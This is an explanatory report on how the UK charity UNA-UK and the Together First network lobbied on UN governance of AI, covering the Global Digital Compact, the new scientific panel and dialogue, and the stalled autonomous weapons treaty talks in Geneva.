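# UNA-UK's advocacy on UN governance of artificial intelligence and the Global Digital Compact

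## What UNA-UK is and how the UN came to take up AI

The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) is a British membership charity that campaigns for a stronger United Nations and presses the British government to support it. Most of its work on artificial intelligence has been a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It also coordinated Together First, a civil society network launched in November 2018 to reform global governance.

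During the same period, UN member states went from a general pledge on digital cooperation in 2020 to the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The Compact is a non-binding framework on digital technology that called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, created both in August 2025. How far campaigners could have shaped that outcome depends on their resources, which are modest in UNA-UK's case, and on what anyone outside government can do at the UN.

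### Origins, members and money

UNA-UK dates from 1945 and is slightly older than the UN. According to UNA-UK's *Our history*, it grew out of the League of Nations Union, the British movement that supported the UN's predecessor, and held its first meeting before governments had finalised the UN Charter. It is not part of the UN. In *The United Kingdom and the United Nations*, the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) describes it as an independent charity. The present company dates from October 2011, and the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, approved its charitable status in February 2012.

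Ian Martin has chaired the board since December 2024. Jane Kinninmont became chief executive in June 2025, after working at the European Leadership Network, a group concerned with nuclear disarmament and security policy, and before that at The Elders and the think tank Chatham House, as UNA-UK announced at the time. Angie Pankhania was interim chief executive for the eleven months before Kinninmont arrived, according to UNA-UK's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). UNA-UK therefore had no permanent chief executive while states were settling much of the UN's approach to civilian AI, including at the summit that adopted the Compact and during part of the negotiation over the two AI bodies.

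UNA-UK's reach is hard to measure. It calls itself a grassroots movement of 20,000 people on an undated page, and its monthly newsletter has more than 15,000 subscribers. It probably has far fewer paying members. An individual subscription costs £10 a year, and subscriptions and donations together brought in £50,260 in 2024–25. That would amount to only about 5,000 members even if it had all come from £10 subscriptions. UNA-UK (2025) acknowledged in its 2026–30 strategy that its membership is ageing and set out to recruit younger people.

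Volunteers also run more than 100 local associations, according to UNA-UK's *UNA Groups*. Some groups form around a theme and meet mostly online. The UNA-UK board accredits the groups, but they are legally and financially autonomous and raise their own money. A letter or motion on AI from a local group is therefore weak evidence of what UNA-UK itself wants.

The accounts for the year to 30 June 2025 record income of £479,989, less than half of the previous year's £1,027,695. UNA-UK reported spending of £818,148, but the Charity Commission's entry for the charity, *United Nations Association*, gives £732,307 for the same year. Income has varied widely, and its peak in the five years covered by the Charity Commission's *Financial history* was £1.82 million in 2022–23. Reserves were about £2.6 million in June 2025, but £1.5 million of that is the value of the London office lease. The trustees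 could freely spend £576,445, which they estimated would cover 14 months of staff costs.

With a staff this small, grants largely determine what the charity works on. When a grant from the Open Society Foundations ended in September 2024, UNA-UK had to stop Blue Smoke, its project on senior UN appointments. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust gave £82,500 over eighteen months for the autonomous weapons campaign, and the Marmot Trust gave £75,000 over three years for work on the legacy of British nuclear tests. The Global Challenges Foundation funded Together First. In 2024–25, UNA-UK ran three thematic programmes, on UN appointments, autonomous weapons and nuclear disarmament. It had no programme on civilian AI, so any staff time spent on the subject was presumably paid for from general funds.

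### Pressing the British government

UNA-UK is a British charity and has no vote at the UN. Much of its effort goes into influencing how ministers use Britain's vote, permanent Security Council seat and veto.

UNA-UK's most regular channel is the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the United Nations, for which it provides the secretariat. Such groups bring together MPs and peers from different parties with a shared interest. They are informal and have no official status in Parliament, as Parallel Parliament's *United Nations APPG* notes, so they cannot change legislation or compel a minister to attend, but they can arrange for ministers to meet interested parliamentarians. On 17 October 2024 the group re-formed after the general election and heard from Lord Collins, the minister responsible for the UN, about the Summit of the Future, where states had adopted the Compact a few weeks earlier.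 UNA-UK's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on the United Nations reinstated in the new parliament* records a discussion of how states reached consensus at the summit despite a last-minute Russian challenge. The Compact's text was already final, so the parliamentarians could only ask what Britain would do with it.

The autonomous weapons campaign uses the same channel more fully. UNA-UK hosts the coordinator of the British branch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants the government to support, help negotiate and then join a treaty. In the second half of 2024 the campaign went to the Labour and Liberal Democrat conferences and held eight meetings with parliamentarians. It followed these with a parliamentary roundtable in February 2025, where an Austrian ambassador and an expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke, and a letter to the Secretary of State.

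UNA-UK wants to do more of this. In its current strategy, it promises closer contact with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, at least four meetings of the parliamentary group each year, and suggestions for party manifestos before the next general election.

### Lobbying at the UN through coalitions

UNA-UK works abroad mostly through alliances, and lists more than a dozen of them. It sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for the UN We Need (C4UN), a platform for civil society groups that want to strengthen the UN. It belongs to the World Federation of United Nations Associations, which has over 100 national members, and to the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2013 it co-founded what is now 1 for 8 Billion, a campaign for a fairer and more open way of choosing the UN Secretary-General.

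That last campaign is the best-documented example of how the charity lobbies. In February 2025, when a General Assembly working group was about to negotiate the rules for the coming selection, UNA-UK produced a briefing that went to all 193 states. It separately briefed ambassadors from the ACT group, 27 states that press for more accountable working methods at the UN, and sent individual delegations comments on the first draft of the resolution. With partners it also launched a public tracker of which states had spoken in favour of a woman Secretary-General, and 1 for 8 Billion held an event alongside the UN's annual meeting on the status of women. In June UNA-UK also lobbied the British government, putting its recommendations to Lord Collins and Foreign Office officials in London.

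UNA-UK reported that the ACT group made "direct references" to its recommendations, including more transparency about who pays for candidates' campaigns. It is difficult to say how much credit UNA-UK deserves, because this is the charity's own account and other organisations were asking for some of the same things. Romania and South Africa led the drafting, governments negotiated the wording, and UNA-UK's suggestions could enter the text only if a state took them up.

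Whatever the subject, campaigners can submit text, brief diplomats, hold events alongside meetings and sometimes speak in consultations. The UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to consult non-governmental organisations, but gives them no vote in any UN body. A coalition can reach many more capitals than a London charity could alone, but its members must agree on common demands, and it becomes harder to tell which of them wanted what.

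The choice of Secretary-General also matters for AI governance, because the Secretary-General can put proposals to governments in a way that campaigners cannot. António Guterres did so several times. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes his departure after a decade in office as coming at a critical time for AI governance. UNA-UK had already made the race to succeed him its campaign priority for 2026, but its stated hopes for the next Secretary-General concerned women's leadership, UN reform and nuclear risk, and did not mention AI.

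### What different UN texts oblige states to do

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. About half of the world's countries have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, but Britain has not joined, so the treaty does not bind the British government.

General Assembly resolutions carry less legal weight. Each state has one vote, and governments may ignore the recommendations addressed to them. Resolutions do have force within the UN itself, where the Assembly can use them to approve a budget, set up a new body or instruct the Secretary-General to write a report. The Security Council, by contrast, has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every state, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoes them.

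"Compact" has no fixed meaning in international law, and states tend to use the word for political promises. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement that the General Assembly adopted as a resolution. It can therefore assign work to the UN, and campaigners can cite it when a government falls short of its commitments, but it does not legally bind the states that agreed to it.

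UNA-UK's campaign on autonomous weapons shows the difference between these texts. In December 2024 the Assembly passed resolution 79/62 on these weapons, with Britain voting in favour, but the resolution did not prohibit any. By UNA-UK's count, 96 states attended the consultations that followed in New York in May 2025, where the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. A panel of scientists and a recurring meeting are much easier to obtain, because the Assembly can create both on its own authority. International limits on which AI systems companies or armies may build would need a treaty, or a great many national laws, to be binding.

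### From the 2020 declaration to the AI bodies

The UN came to civilian AI by way of a more general interest in digital technology. In outline, the main steps were these:

- 21 September 2020: member states adopted, without a vote, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the commemoration of the 75th anniversary of the United Nations* (2020). It made twelve commitments, one of them to improve digital cooperation, as the United Nations reported.
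- 10 September 2021: Guterres presented *Our Common Agenda*, his response to the declaration. The report proposed a Global Digital Compact for states to agree at a Summit of the Future, and it drew on a public consultation to which, according to UNA-UK's *UN Briefing*, the charity contributed.
- July 2023: the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Britain had the presidency that month, and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, took the chair, as recorded on a running news page, UNA-UK's *Campaigning to stop killer robots* (2018).
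- 26 October 2023: Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.
- 22–23 September 2024: the Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact annexed to it.
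- August 2025: after a further round of talks between governments, the General Assembly passed the resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts assess evidence for member states, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a recurring meeting of governments and other participants.

Outsiders had their best chances to contribute to the Compact early on. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running guide to the process, a public call for contributions stayed open until 30 April 2023. Between March and June of that year, the Rwandan and Swedish diplomats in charge held sessions on eight themes, including one on AI and other emerging technologies. They also consulted civil society, young people and academics separately from companies and technical experts.

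In May 2023, Guterres issued the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact*, which suggested an advisory body on AI. He convened one five months later. He described the brief as one of his "inputs" to the summit, and states could turn down his suggestions, too.

Sweden and Zambia led the final stage. They consulted outside groups again on 1 March 2024, took written comments until 8 March and published a first full draft on 1 April. Governments then went through it in formal readings on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May. The draft already included an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. A campaign group that wanted to strengthen or replace either one now had to find a government willing to argue for the change.

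## Together First and its proposals for global institutions

Together First campaigned for better management of catastrophic risks, from pandemics to nuclear weapons, and counted new technology among those risks from the beginning. In 2020 it made a ban on autonomous weapons one of its ten priorities. It did not propose a general institution for AI, probably because of the way it chose its priorities.

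### Founders, funding and control

In May 2018 the Global Challenges Foundation, which supports work on major threats to humanity, hosted the New Shape Forum. Some participants later formed a working group. UNA-UK says it coordinated the group, which the foundation supported along with four others.

The group launched Together First at the first Paris Peace Forum, on 11–13 November 2018. Staff invited people there to cast a "veto" against bad governance, and hundreds signed, including three Nobel Peace Prize winners (UNA-UK, *Together First campaign launched at Paris Peace Forum*, 2018). For the following year, the organisers planned a public web portal for reform ideas and several commissions to draw up a new profile of global risks. They also planned to test which ideas were politically and legally feasible, then build a campaign around each of the best. A focus group and a public consultation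 seem to have replaced the commissions.

UNA-UK (2019) named three partners in the launch: the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank; the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank; and the Chinese Initiative on International Law. *Together First*, a page from the Soroptimist women's organisation SIGBI, also lists CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups.

The size of the network depends on who counts as a member. UNA-UK reported over 150 NGOs in 2019 and over 200 organisations in 2021, but its undated *Rising to the Challenge* puts the number that had signed up at 50. Organisations joined by signing a statement of values, which required little of them, so even the larger figures are better evidence of goodwill than of how many groups were lobbying.

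A much smaller number of people controlled the project. The Global Challenges Foundation provided UNA-UK's core funding for it, and the two managed it jointly. Representatives of the founding organisations helped with decisions, and a focus group of twelve set the general direction. Its members included specialists in global governance and catastrophic risk, as well as people from groups that diplomats seldom hear from. A March 2022 copy of the Together First "about us" page lists Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, who chaired a Chinese national committee on AI governance, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN. An adviser to the foundation also sat in the group, so the funder had a say in the project's direction as well as its management. A separate advisory council of well-known supporters offered occasional advice.

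### The call for ideas

The consultation opened in 2019, and anyone could submit a proposal online. UNA-UK also invited proposals from its members at a one-day meeting in London on 2 November that year. Each participant chose one risk from a list that included "the threat of new and emerging technology", summarised a proposal in 12 words and explained in up to 500 words how it would help. According to UNA-UK's *Together First Activist Summit*, the organisers wanted "solutions rather than resolutions" and preferred ways to carry out existing ideas over new ideas.

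Together First also held dialogues with participants from all the UN's regions. It put the results of the consultation in a searchable online database, where visitors could endorse ideas and offer help. It also asked member states and others which ideas seemed feasible. According to UNA-UK, the process took 18 months.

The network also commissioned expert reports. For Together First's *Reforming the UN Security Council* (2020), the former UN lawyer Mona Ali Khalil looked for improvements that would not require amending the UN Charter, a step the report called "difficult and potentially impossible". For example, she recommended that states make more use of "Uniting for Peace", a procedure that lets the General Assembly take up a crisis when a veto has blocked the Council. Most of the network's work likewise favours changes that could be made soon.

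### Why UN reforms fail, according to Sam Daws

That preference was based on a theory of why earlier reforms had achieved so little. Before the consultation began, the network had asked Sam Daws, a UN specialist at Oxford who had worked for Secretary-General Kofi Annan, for an explanation. In Together First's *How to save the world* (2019), he argued that governments have already agreed what to do about most catastrophic risks, but fail to do it because their interests conflict, money is short, institutions get in the way, or leaders refuse to face the danger.

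Daws concluded from this that "big bang" proposals without a path to adoption "will stay on the shelf", because no central authority exists that could adopt a grand new design. Daws advised anyone who wanted results by about 2030 to build on plans that states had already accepted, and to specify who should act and who should pay. Campaigners should be wary of scrapping existing bodies, Daws argued, because governments are now less willing to cooperate and might agree on something worse. Supporters of a report should also expect to spend at least as long lobbying for it after publication as was spent producing it. Daws thought such lobbying could work, since "political will" changes when charities, sympathetic governments and UN officials push together.

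He supports that last point with successes such as the treaty banning landmines and the International Criminal Court, as well as UNA-UK's own campaign on the choice of Secretary-General. The report does not compare these with coalitions that tried the same methods and failed, so it cannot show how often the methods work.

The theory is also of little help with AI, because it relies on campaigners building on agreed plans, and few existed. Daws acknowledged that there was no comprehensive framework for emerging technology, partly because the risks were new and partly because many of the technologies have military uses. Autonomous weapons were an exception, with UN talks already under way in Geneva and an established campaign for a treaty, and Daws suggested that helping such campaigns could be effective. He otherwise treated AI mainly as something that could make other threats worse, or as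 a tool for analysing data. He also suggested that coalitions of charities could help design treaties or codes of conduct, which might become "building blocks" for a wider mechanism on new technology, but he did not describe what that mechanism would do.

### The ten "stepping stones"

Together First published its to-do list for world leaders in May 2020 as *Stepping Stones for a Better Future*. It had picked the ideas "most likely to be at a tipping point", meaning that a concerted campaign could get them adopted in the foreseeable future. UNA-UK's *Together First launches new report* lists ten, which fall under the report's four aims:

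- to involve citizens: a high-level champion for civil society and a UN youth council;
- to improve leadership and accountability: appointments on merit, and accountability for states that violate "planetary boundaries", the limits beyond which environmental damage becomes dangerous;
- to strengthen peace and security: a Security Council that "acts or gets out of the way", a stronger Peacebuilding Commission, people-centred peacekeeping, and a joint approach to climate and security;
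- to manage existential risks: a ban on killer robots and a ban on nuclear weapons.

Autonomous weapons are the only item on the list of ten that concerns AI directly. The list has no proposal for an AI agency, a scientific panel or rules for civilian systems. The selection rule favoured causes that already had a campaign and a forum, and a new AI body had neither in 2020, so the omission does not show that the network thought civilian AI harmless. The online hub held a larger pool of ideas, including contributions on science and climate from a partner group, as International Environment Forum's *Progress report on UN75* (2020) notes. The network itself chose only the ten on the list, so the other ideas in the hub are evidence only of what their senders wanted.

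Together First also described the two bans as possible models for managing other risks. Its sense of a tipping point was right about the nuclear ban treaty, which gained its fiftieth ratification in October 2020 and entered into force three months later, though without any nuclear-armed state. It was at least six years early about autonomous weapons. Governments were still discussing whether to negotiate a treaty on them in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

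### The paper on following up the UN's 75th anniversary

After states adopted the UN's 75th anniversary declaration in September 2020, members of the network suggested ideas for the Secretary-General's report in response. Their suggestions, collected in Together First's *Ideas for follow-up to UN75 Declaration*, range from free access to water to peacebuilding reform. The paper mentions AI by name only in a call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but three of its suggestions are relevant to how the UN might govern it.

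The first half of the paper proposes expert panels on areas of global risk, "modelled on but lighter touch than" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC takes years over each assessment, and governments approve its main summaries line by line. A lighter panel could advise much faster, which matters more for software because it changes faster than the climate. The paper suggests that the Secretary-General might be able to set one up without asking member states. However, governments could be less committed to such a panel. Daws believed that the IPCC's scientific case had persuaded states to join the Paris climate agreement, but governments may find it easier to ignore findings they had no part in approving.

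A few paragraphs later, the paper discusses digital technology mostly as a benefit, for example in education and clean energy. It proposes that the UN treat the dangers of digital technology under peace and security, human rights or disarmament, "rather than grouping everything 'digital' together". In its second half, however, the paper calls for a "new forum for digital cooperation, bringing together functions from ITU, GGE etc." The ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies. GGE stands for "group of governmental experts". The paper does not specify which group, but it is most likely the one that discussed how international law applies to cyberattacks.

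The forum seems to conflict with the paper's own advice. It would combine telecommunications standards with cyber security, grouping digital matters across the civilian and military sides of the UN, which is roughly what the paper warns against. The forum may have been intended only for cooperation, with the dangers left to other bodies, but the expert groups deal largely with dangers. More probably, nobody reconciled the two passages. The paper is presented as "initial thoughts from members", and the forum is one line in a list of ideas sorted by theme.

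Expert panels would work with either arrangement. One group of scientists could assess a technology as a whole, and diplomats working on disarmament or human rights could use the findings. Without a shared assessment, dividing the subject carries its own risk for AI, because a hospital, a police force and an army can all use the same system. States later divided the subject by limiting the Global Digital Compact to "the non-military domain".

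### How much reached *Our Common Agenda*

UNA-UK states that Together First's priorities "were reflected" in *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report. In its briefing at the time, UNA-UK wrote more cautiously that a number of the recommendations echoed the network's proposals. The table compares requests from *Stepping Stones* and the follow-up paper with Guterres's recommendations. The briefing describes all but two of these recommendations. Natalie Samarasinghe, then UNA-UK's chief executive, mentioned those two, the Global Digital Compact and the promise to explore a civil society champion, in an interview for CIVICUS's *Civil society has always been an integral part of the UN ecosystem*.

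| Together First asked for | *Our Common Agenda* offered | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A high-level civil society champion | A promise to explore the idea, and a civil society contact point in every UN entity | Partial |
| A UN youth council | An upgraded UN Youth Office | Partial |
| A Future Generations Council | A special envoy and a declaration on future generations | Partial |
| A new role for the dormant Trusteeship Council, overseeing global commons or hearing from outside groups | A new role for it, deliberating on behalf of future generations | Close |
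| A body to coordinate the UN, international lenders and others | A summit every two years of the G20, UN leaders and international lenders | Close |
| A rethink of GDP, and action on tax evasion and illicit finance | Measures to complement GDP, and a joint structure on financial integrity | Close |
| Expert panels on global risks | A "Futures Lab" to model the effects of policy, and an emergency platform for large crises | Loose |
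| A new forum for digital cooperation | A Global Digital Compact, which is an agreement and not a forum | Loose |

UNA-UK's claim is fair for the follow-up paper but somewhat overstated for the ten priorities. Of those, only the champion and the youth council have a clear counterpart in these two accounts, and Guterres did not adopt either in the form requested. Samarasinghe told CIVICUS that civil society inclusion was the "biggest disappointment" for many. Guterres could have appointed a champion on his own authority, and she said there was some bewilderment that he had not. She also said that UNA-UK and its partners wanted more emphasis on autonomous weapons and the nuclear ban treaty, the subjects of the network's two proposals on existential risk.

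Where the texts agree, others had often asked for the same thing. Guterres drew on a consultation of 1.5 million people and 60,000 organisations. IISD's *UN75 People's Forum Adopts Recommendations for Strengthening Multilateralism* reports that a civil society forum in May 2020 had called for a senior UN official for civil society. The follow-up paper traces its Trusteeship Council idea to a commission in 1994.

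The Summit of the Future is a better case for some influence, although it is not among the ten priorities or in the follow-up paper. UNA-UK called a summit in 2023 a "key element" of its advocacy with its partners. In June 2021, three months before Guterres's report, the Stimson Center (2021), one of Together First's founders, publicly proposed a world summit on global governance for 2023 and named Together First among the networks that could help to lead it. Guterres could therefore have drawn on this proposal, but the timing does not show that he did.

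Together First's proposals and *Our Common Agenda* have almost nothing in common on civilian AI. A United Nations summary sheet lists "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence" among the digital proposals of *Our Common Agenda*. This went further than Together First's published priorities, since neither *Stepping Stones* nor the follow-up paper had asked for it. But it was only a heading and did not specify who would regulate what. According to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Way Forward on Proposals for Our Common Agenda*, the report contained 90 proposals, many of which needed the agreement of member states. In November 2021 governments agreed by consensus to start considering them.

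### Whether the network still exists

Together First no longer appears to be active. Neither the copy of UNA-UK's coalitions page archived in November 2025 nor the website's menu of current projects lists it. Some older pages still describe the network in the present tense, but that is weak evidence that it is still running.

The coalitions page also gives a clue to when the work stopped. Marissa Conway appears there as chief executive, and an interim had replaced her by the summer of 2024, so UNA-UK probably drew up the list before then. If so, the charity had stopped listing Together First among its alliances before states met for the summit that the network had campaigned to bring about.

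## What UNA-UK has asked for on AI since 2023

Since 2023 UNA-UK has mainly asked Britain to help start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, and to do so through the General Assembly because the existing talks in Geneva had stalled. Its requests on civilian AI are much harder to find, and the most specific one comes from a coalition it belongs to. The British government has tended to treat the two subjects separately. It wanted weapons left out of the Global Digital Compact, and by late 2026 it was offering to lead on safety standards for advanced AI through the G20.

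### The July 2023 Security Council debate

Britain made AI a priority for its month chairing the Security Council. James Kariuki, its deputy ambassador, said beforehand that the government wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how countries could cooperate, according to PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). At the debate on 18 July, the Council heard from Guterres, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

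*UN Security Council holds first ever debate on AI, peace and security* (2023), UNA-UK's response to the meeting, is mostly about weapons. UNA-UK hoped the debate showed that Britain was willing to "pursue new avenues" on AI in weapon systems, since the issue had "reached a dead end" in Geneva. It asked Britain to take the matter to the General Assembly that autumn, where support for a treaty process was growing. It also urged Britain to work with Austria, whose disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, had warned that time to regulate these weapons was running out.

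Earlier in July, Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, had told UNA-UK's Ben Donaldson that the "two big areas of concern" would be autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons. UNA-UK therefore had some reason to expect James Cleverly to discuss autonomous weapons, but his speech touched only briefly on accountability for decisions in battle and did not refer to them explicitly. UNA-UK complained about this and promised to find out what had happened. Woodward had not promised a British proposal, so Cleverly did not break a commitment.

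UNA-UK also hoped that autonomous weapons would be on the programme of the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host that autumn. The declaration governments signed there, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, does not mention them. The General Assembly took up the subject in December, but Austria, rather than Britain, led the resolution, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views.

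UNA-UK said little about civilian AI beyond reporting Guterres's remarks. He had encouraged states to debate how to set up AI governance mechanisms and called the Summit of the Future an "ideal opportunity" for decisions on related issues, including human control over nuclear weapons. According to PassBlue, he had also proposed a UN watchdog for AI. UNA-UK took no position on a watchdog in its response, and every request it made of Britain concerned weapons.

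### How one state can block the Geneva talks

The Geneva forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a proposal.

An opponent can hold up the agenda, then the mandate to negotiate, and then the final text. It may not need to refuse outright, because supporters who fear getting nothing have a reason to accept weaker wording.

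The General Assembly, however, can decide by vote, and no state has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states voting, while important questions need two-thirds. A majority can therefore open treaty negotiations that a major power opposes. The Assembly did this for the nuclear ban treaty, which states negotiated in 2017 without the nuclear-armed powers.

The disadvantage of moving to the Assembly is that opponents can stay away from the talks and then refuse to join the treaty. Consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks, and anything they agree to in Geneva is more likely to affect what their armies do. A treaty would be easier to reach in the Assembly, but fewer of these powers would probably join it. UNA-UK's 2023 response did not discuss this trade-off.

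### A ban or a set of rules?

The treaty UNA-UK and its partners want has changed somewhat. In 2021, after the government published a review of defence and foreign policy, UNA-UK and other members of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty "to prohibit the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems". They also wanted Britain to oppose all weapons that can target people autonomously, and to write an ethical code for its own use of new military technology. In the review, the government planned to spend at least £6.6 billion on military research over four years, and the campaigners objected that spending on military AI was going ahead without the necessary controls.

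UNA-UK's undated page *Campaign to stop killer robots* describes a narrower prohibition, on autonomous weapons that target humans and that people cannot meaningfully control. According to the page, the global campaign asks all states in the meantime to adopt a national moratorium, commit to following international humanitarian and human rights law, and be as open as possible about how they review new weapons.

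By 2025 the British campaign was presenting the treaty mainly as a set of rules. On 4 February 2025 Melanie Ward MP chaired the parliamentary roundtable mentioned earlier. The speakers included Kmentt, Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons cause. In its account of the meeting, which UNA-UK republished, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2025) wrote that the treaty would let states develop these weapons within agreed limits rather than ban them outright.

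Drew argued that the gap lies in how states interpret international humanitarian law, not in the law itself, which already protects civilians in war. These interpretations, in her view, have led to permissive uses of autonomous weapons. A treaty could settle some questions of interpretation by limiting how long such a weapon operates and in what circumstances, especially near civilians. The campaign placed the most emphasis on systems that target people.

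Britain could accept this demand more easily than the one from 2021. The campaign called the British position "very close" to that of the Red Cross and the other speakers, and saw early signs of change in the prime minister's recent remarks at the UN. Minor said that more than 130 states already supported negotiations.

The main disagreement was over whether to go ahead without Russia and China. Kmentt acknowledged that some Western states were hesitant, but warned that regulation would become harder the longer they waited, because the weapons would spread, eventually to terrorist groups. His argument assumes that a treaty could slow that spread even if large producers stayed outside it, but the campaign's account includes no evidence on this.

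Russia had repeatedly blocked the move from discussions to negotiations, so the panellists also suggested holding talks outside the UN or finding a government to sponsor the treaty. States had negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN, and Britain joined both.

### The missed 2026 target

At the Security Council debate in 2023, Guterres announced that his *New Agenda for Peace* would call for states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. States will not meet that target, because as of early December 2026 they have not agreed to begin negotiations.

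The CCW's review conference in Geneva, on 16–20 November, was the last obvious chance to do so that year. Diplomats were already doubtful in September, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, which would still have missed Guterres's date. Britain did not support the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. Three large European allies signed it, so Britain's absence is difficult to explain as solidarity with NATO.

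The conference then showed how the consensus rule works in practice. On the first day, Russia stalled proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). On the Friday, the talks ran past their deadline, with negotiators considering a non-binding deal (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). They ended just before 5am on Saturday 21 November.

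Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). A binding protocol is still possible, but any party can block it.

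The result supports UNA-UK's judgement in 2023 that Geneva was a dead end. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again drawing on The Guardian, notes that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years. A large majority of the states at the conference wanted a mandate for a binding treaty but failed to secure it.

It is less clear that the General Assembly would do better. Stop Killer Robots, the global campaign, counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is just over half of the UN's 193 members and well below Minor's figure of 130, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. Abstentions do not count in Assembly votes, so 98 states could be enough to open negotiations. But some may want a treaty only if the United States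 and Russia take part, and so might not vote to move the talks out of Geneva.

### The Interim People's Pact and civilian AI

The clearest request on civilian AI linked to UNA-UK is in the *Interim Peopleʼs Pact for the Future* (2023). C4UN organised consultations for it from January 2023. More than 1,600 people took part in seven online rounds, and over 100 organisations helped prepare a forum in New York and online on 20–21 March. The resulting working draft came out in May and was meant to feed civil society's ideas into the Summit of the Future.

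The four recommendations in its chapter on the Global Digital Compact are to speed up existing UN initiatives, "democratize" the internet, protect human rights and privacy online, and close the digital divide. Most of the detail concerns the internet. For example, the chapter calls for universal connectivity by 2030, an end to internet shutdowns, and better use of existing UN bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy.

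The chapter proposes a "multi-stakeholder forum" on the governance of AI and other emerging technologies. "Multi-stakeholder" usually means that companies, technical experts and civil society take part alongside governments. The forum would try to reduce the risks to freedoms, livelihoods and security, and would build on principles already adopted by UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The chapter also mentions a need for rules and safeguards on the use of AI. It does not specify who would run the forum, how often it would meet or whether governments would have to respond to its conclusions. The proposal is still more specific than the one for a digital forum in Together First's earlier paper.

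The forum is better evidence of what the C4UN coalition could agree on than of what UNA-UK wanted. UNA-UK sits on C4UN's steering committee, but the chapter does not attribute the idea to any one organisation. The document's other priorities overlap only partly with UNA-UK's. They include an open and transparent selection of the Secretary-General, a long-standing UNA-UK cause, but autonomous weapons are not among the five recommendations on peace and security. Autonomous weapons are the subject of UNA-UK's main AI campaign, so one would expect to see them there if UNA-UK had shaped the passages on AI.

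The campaign's account of the 2025 roundtable records no request about the Global Digital Compact, the High-level Advisory Body on AI or the proposed scientific panel. The parliamentary group's meeting on the Summit of the Future, in October 2024, came too late to influence the Compact. UNA-UK may have raised these subjects in private meetings, which often leave no public record.

### The British government's position

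Britain had set out its wishes for the Compact on 28 April 2023, in its *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). It wanted a "proportionate, risk-based approach" to AI that deals with risks in the specific settings where people use it. This matched its domestic policy, under which existing regulators were to apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, to their own industries. Britain suggested these five principles and the OECD's as reference points for the Compact.

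In its submission, Britain agreed with campaigners about participation. It wanted outside groups to be able to attend and contribute to the negotiations, and suggested that they might even help with the drafting. But it also asked states to "avoid creating new structures", because the UN landscape was already crowded. A new AI forum like the one in the People's Pact would have been hard to reconcile with that request. States still went on to create two new AI bodies.

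Britain asked states to exclude autonomous weapons from the Compact because the expert group in Geneva was already considering them. This left the question in a forum that UNA-UK would describe as a dead end less than three months later, although dividing the work makes sense if both forums can reach decisions. UNA-UK also criticised Russia at the July debate for objecting to the "duplication" of UN efforts, which it called a common tactic for stifling progress. It did not mention that Britain had just used the same argument. The Compact's restriction to non-military uses is in line with Britain's request.

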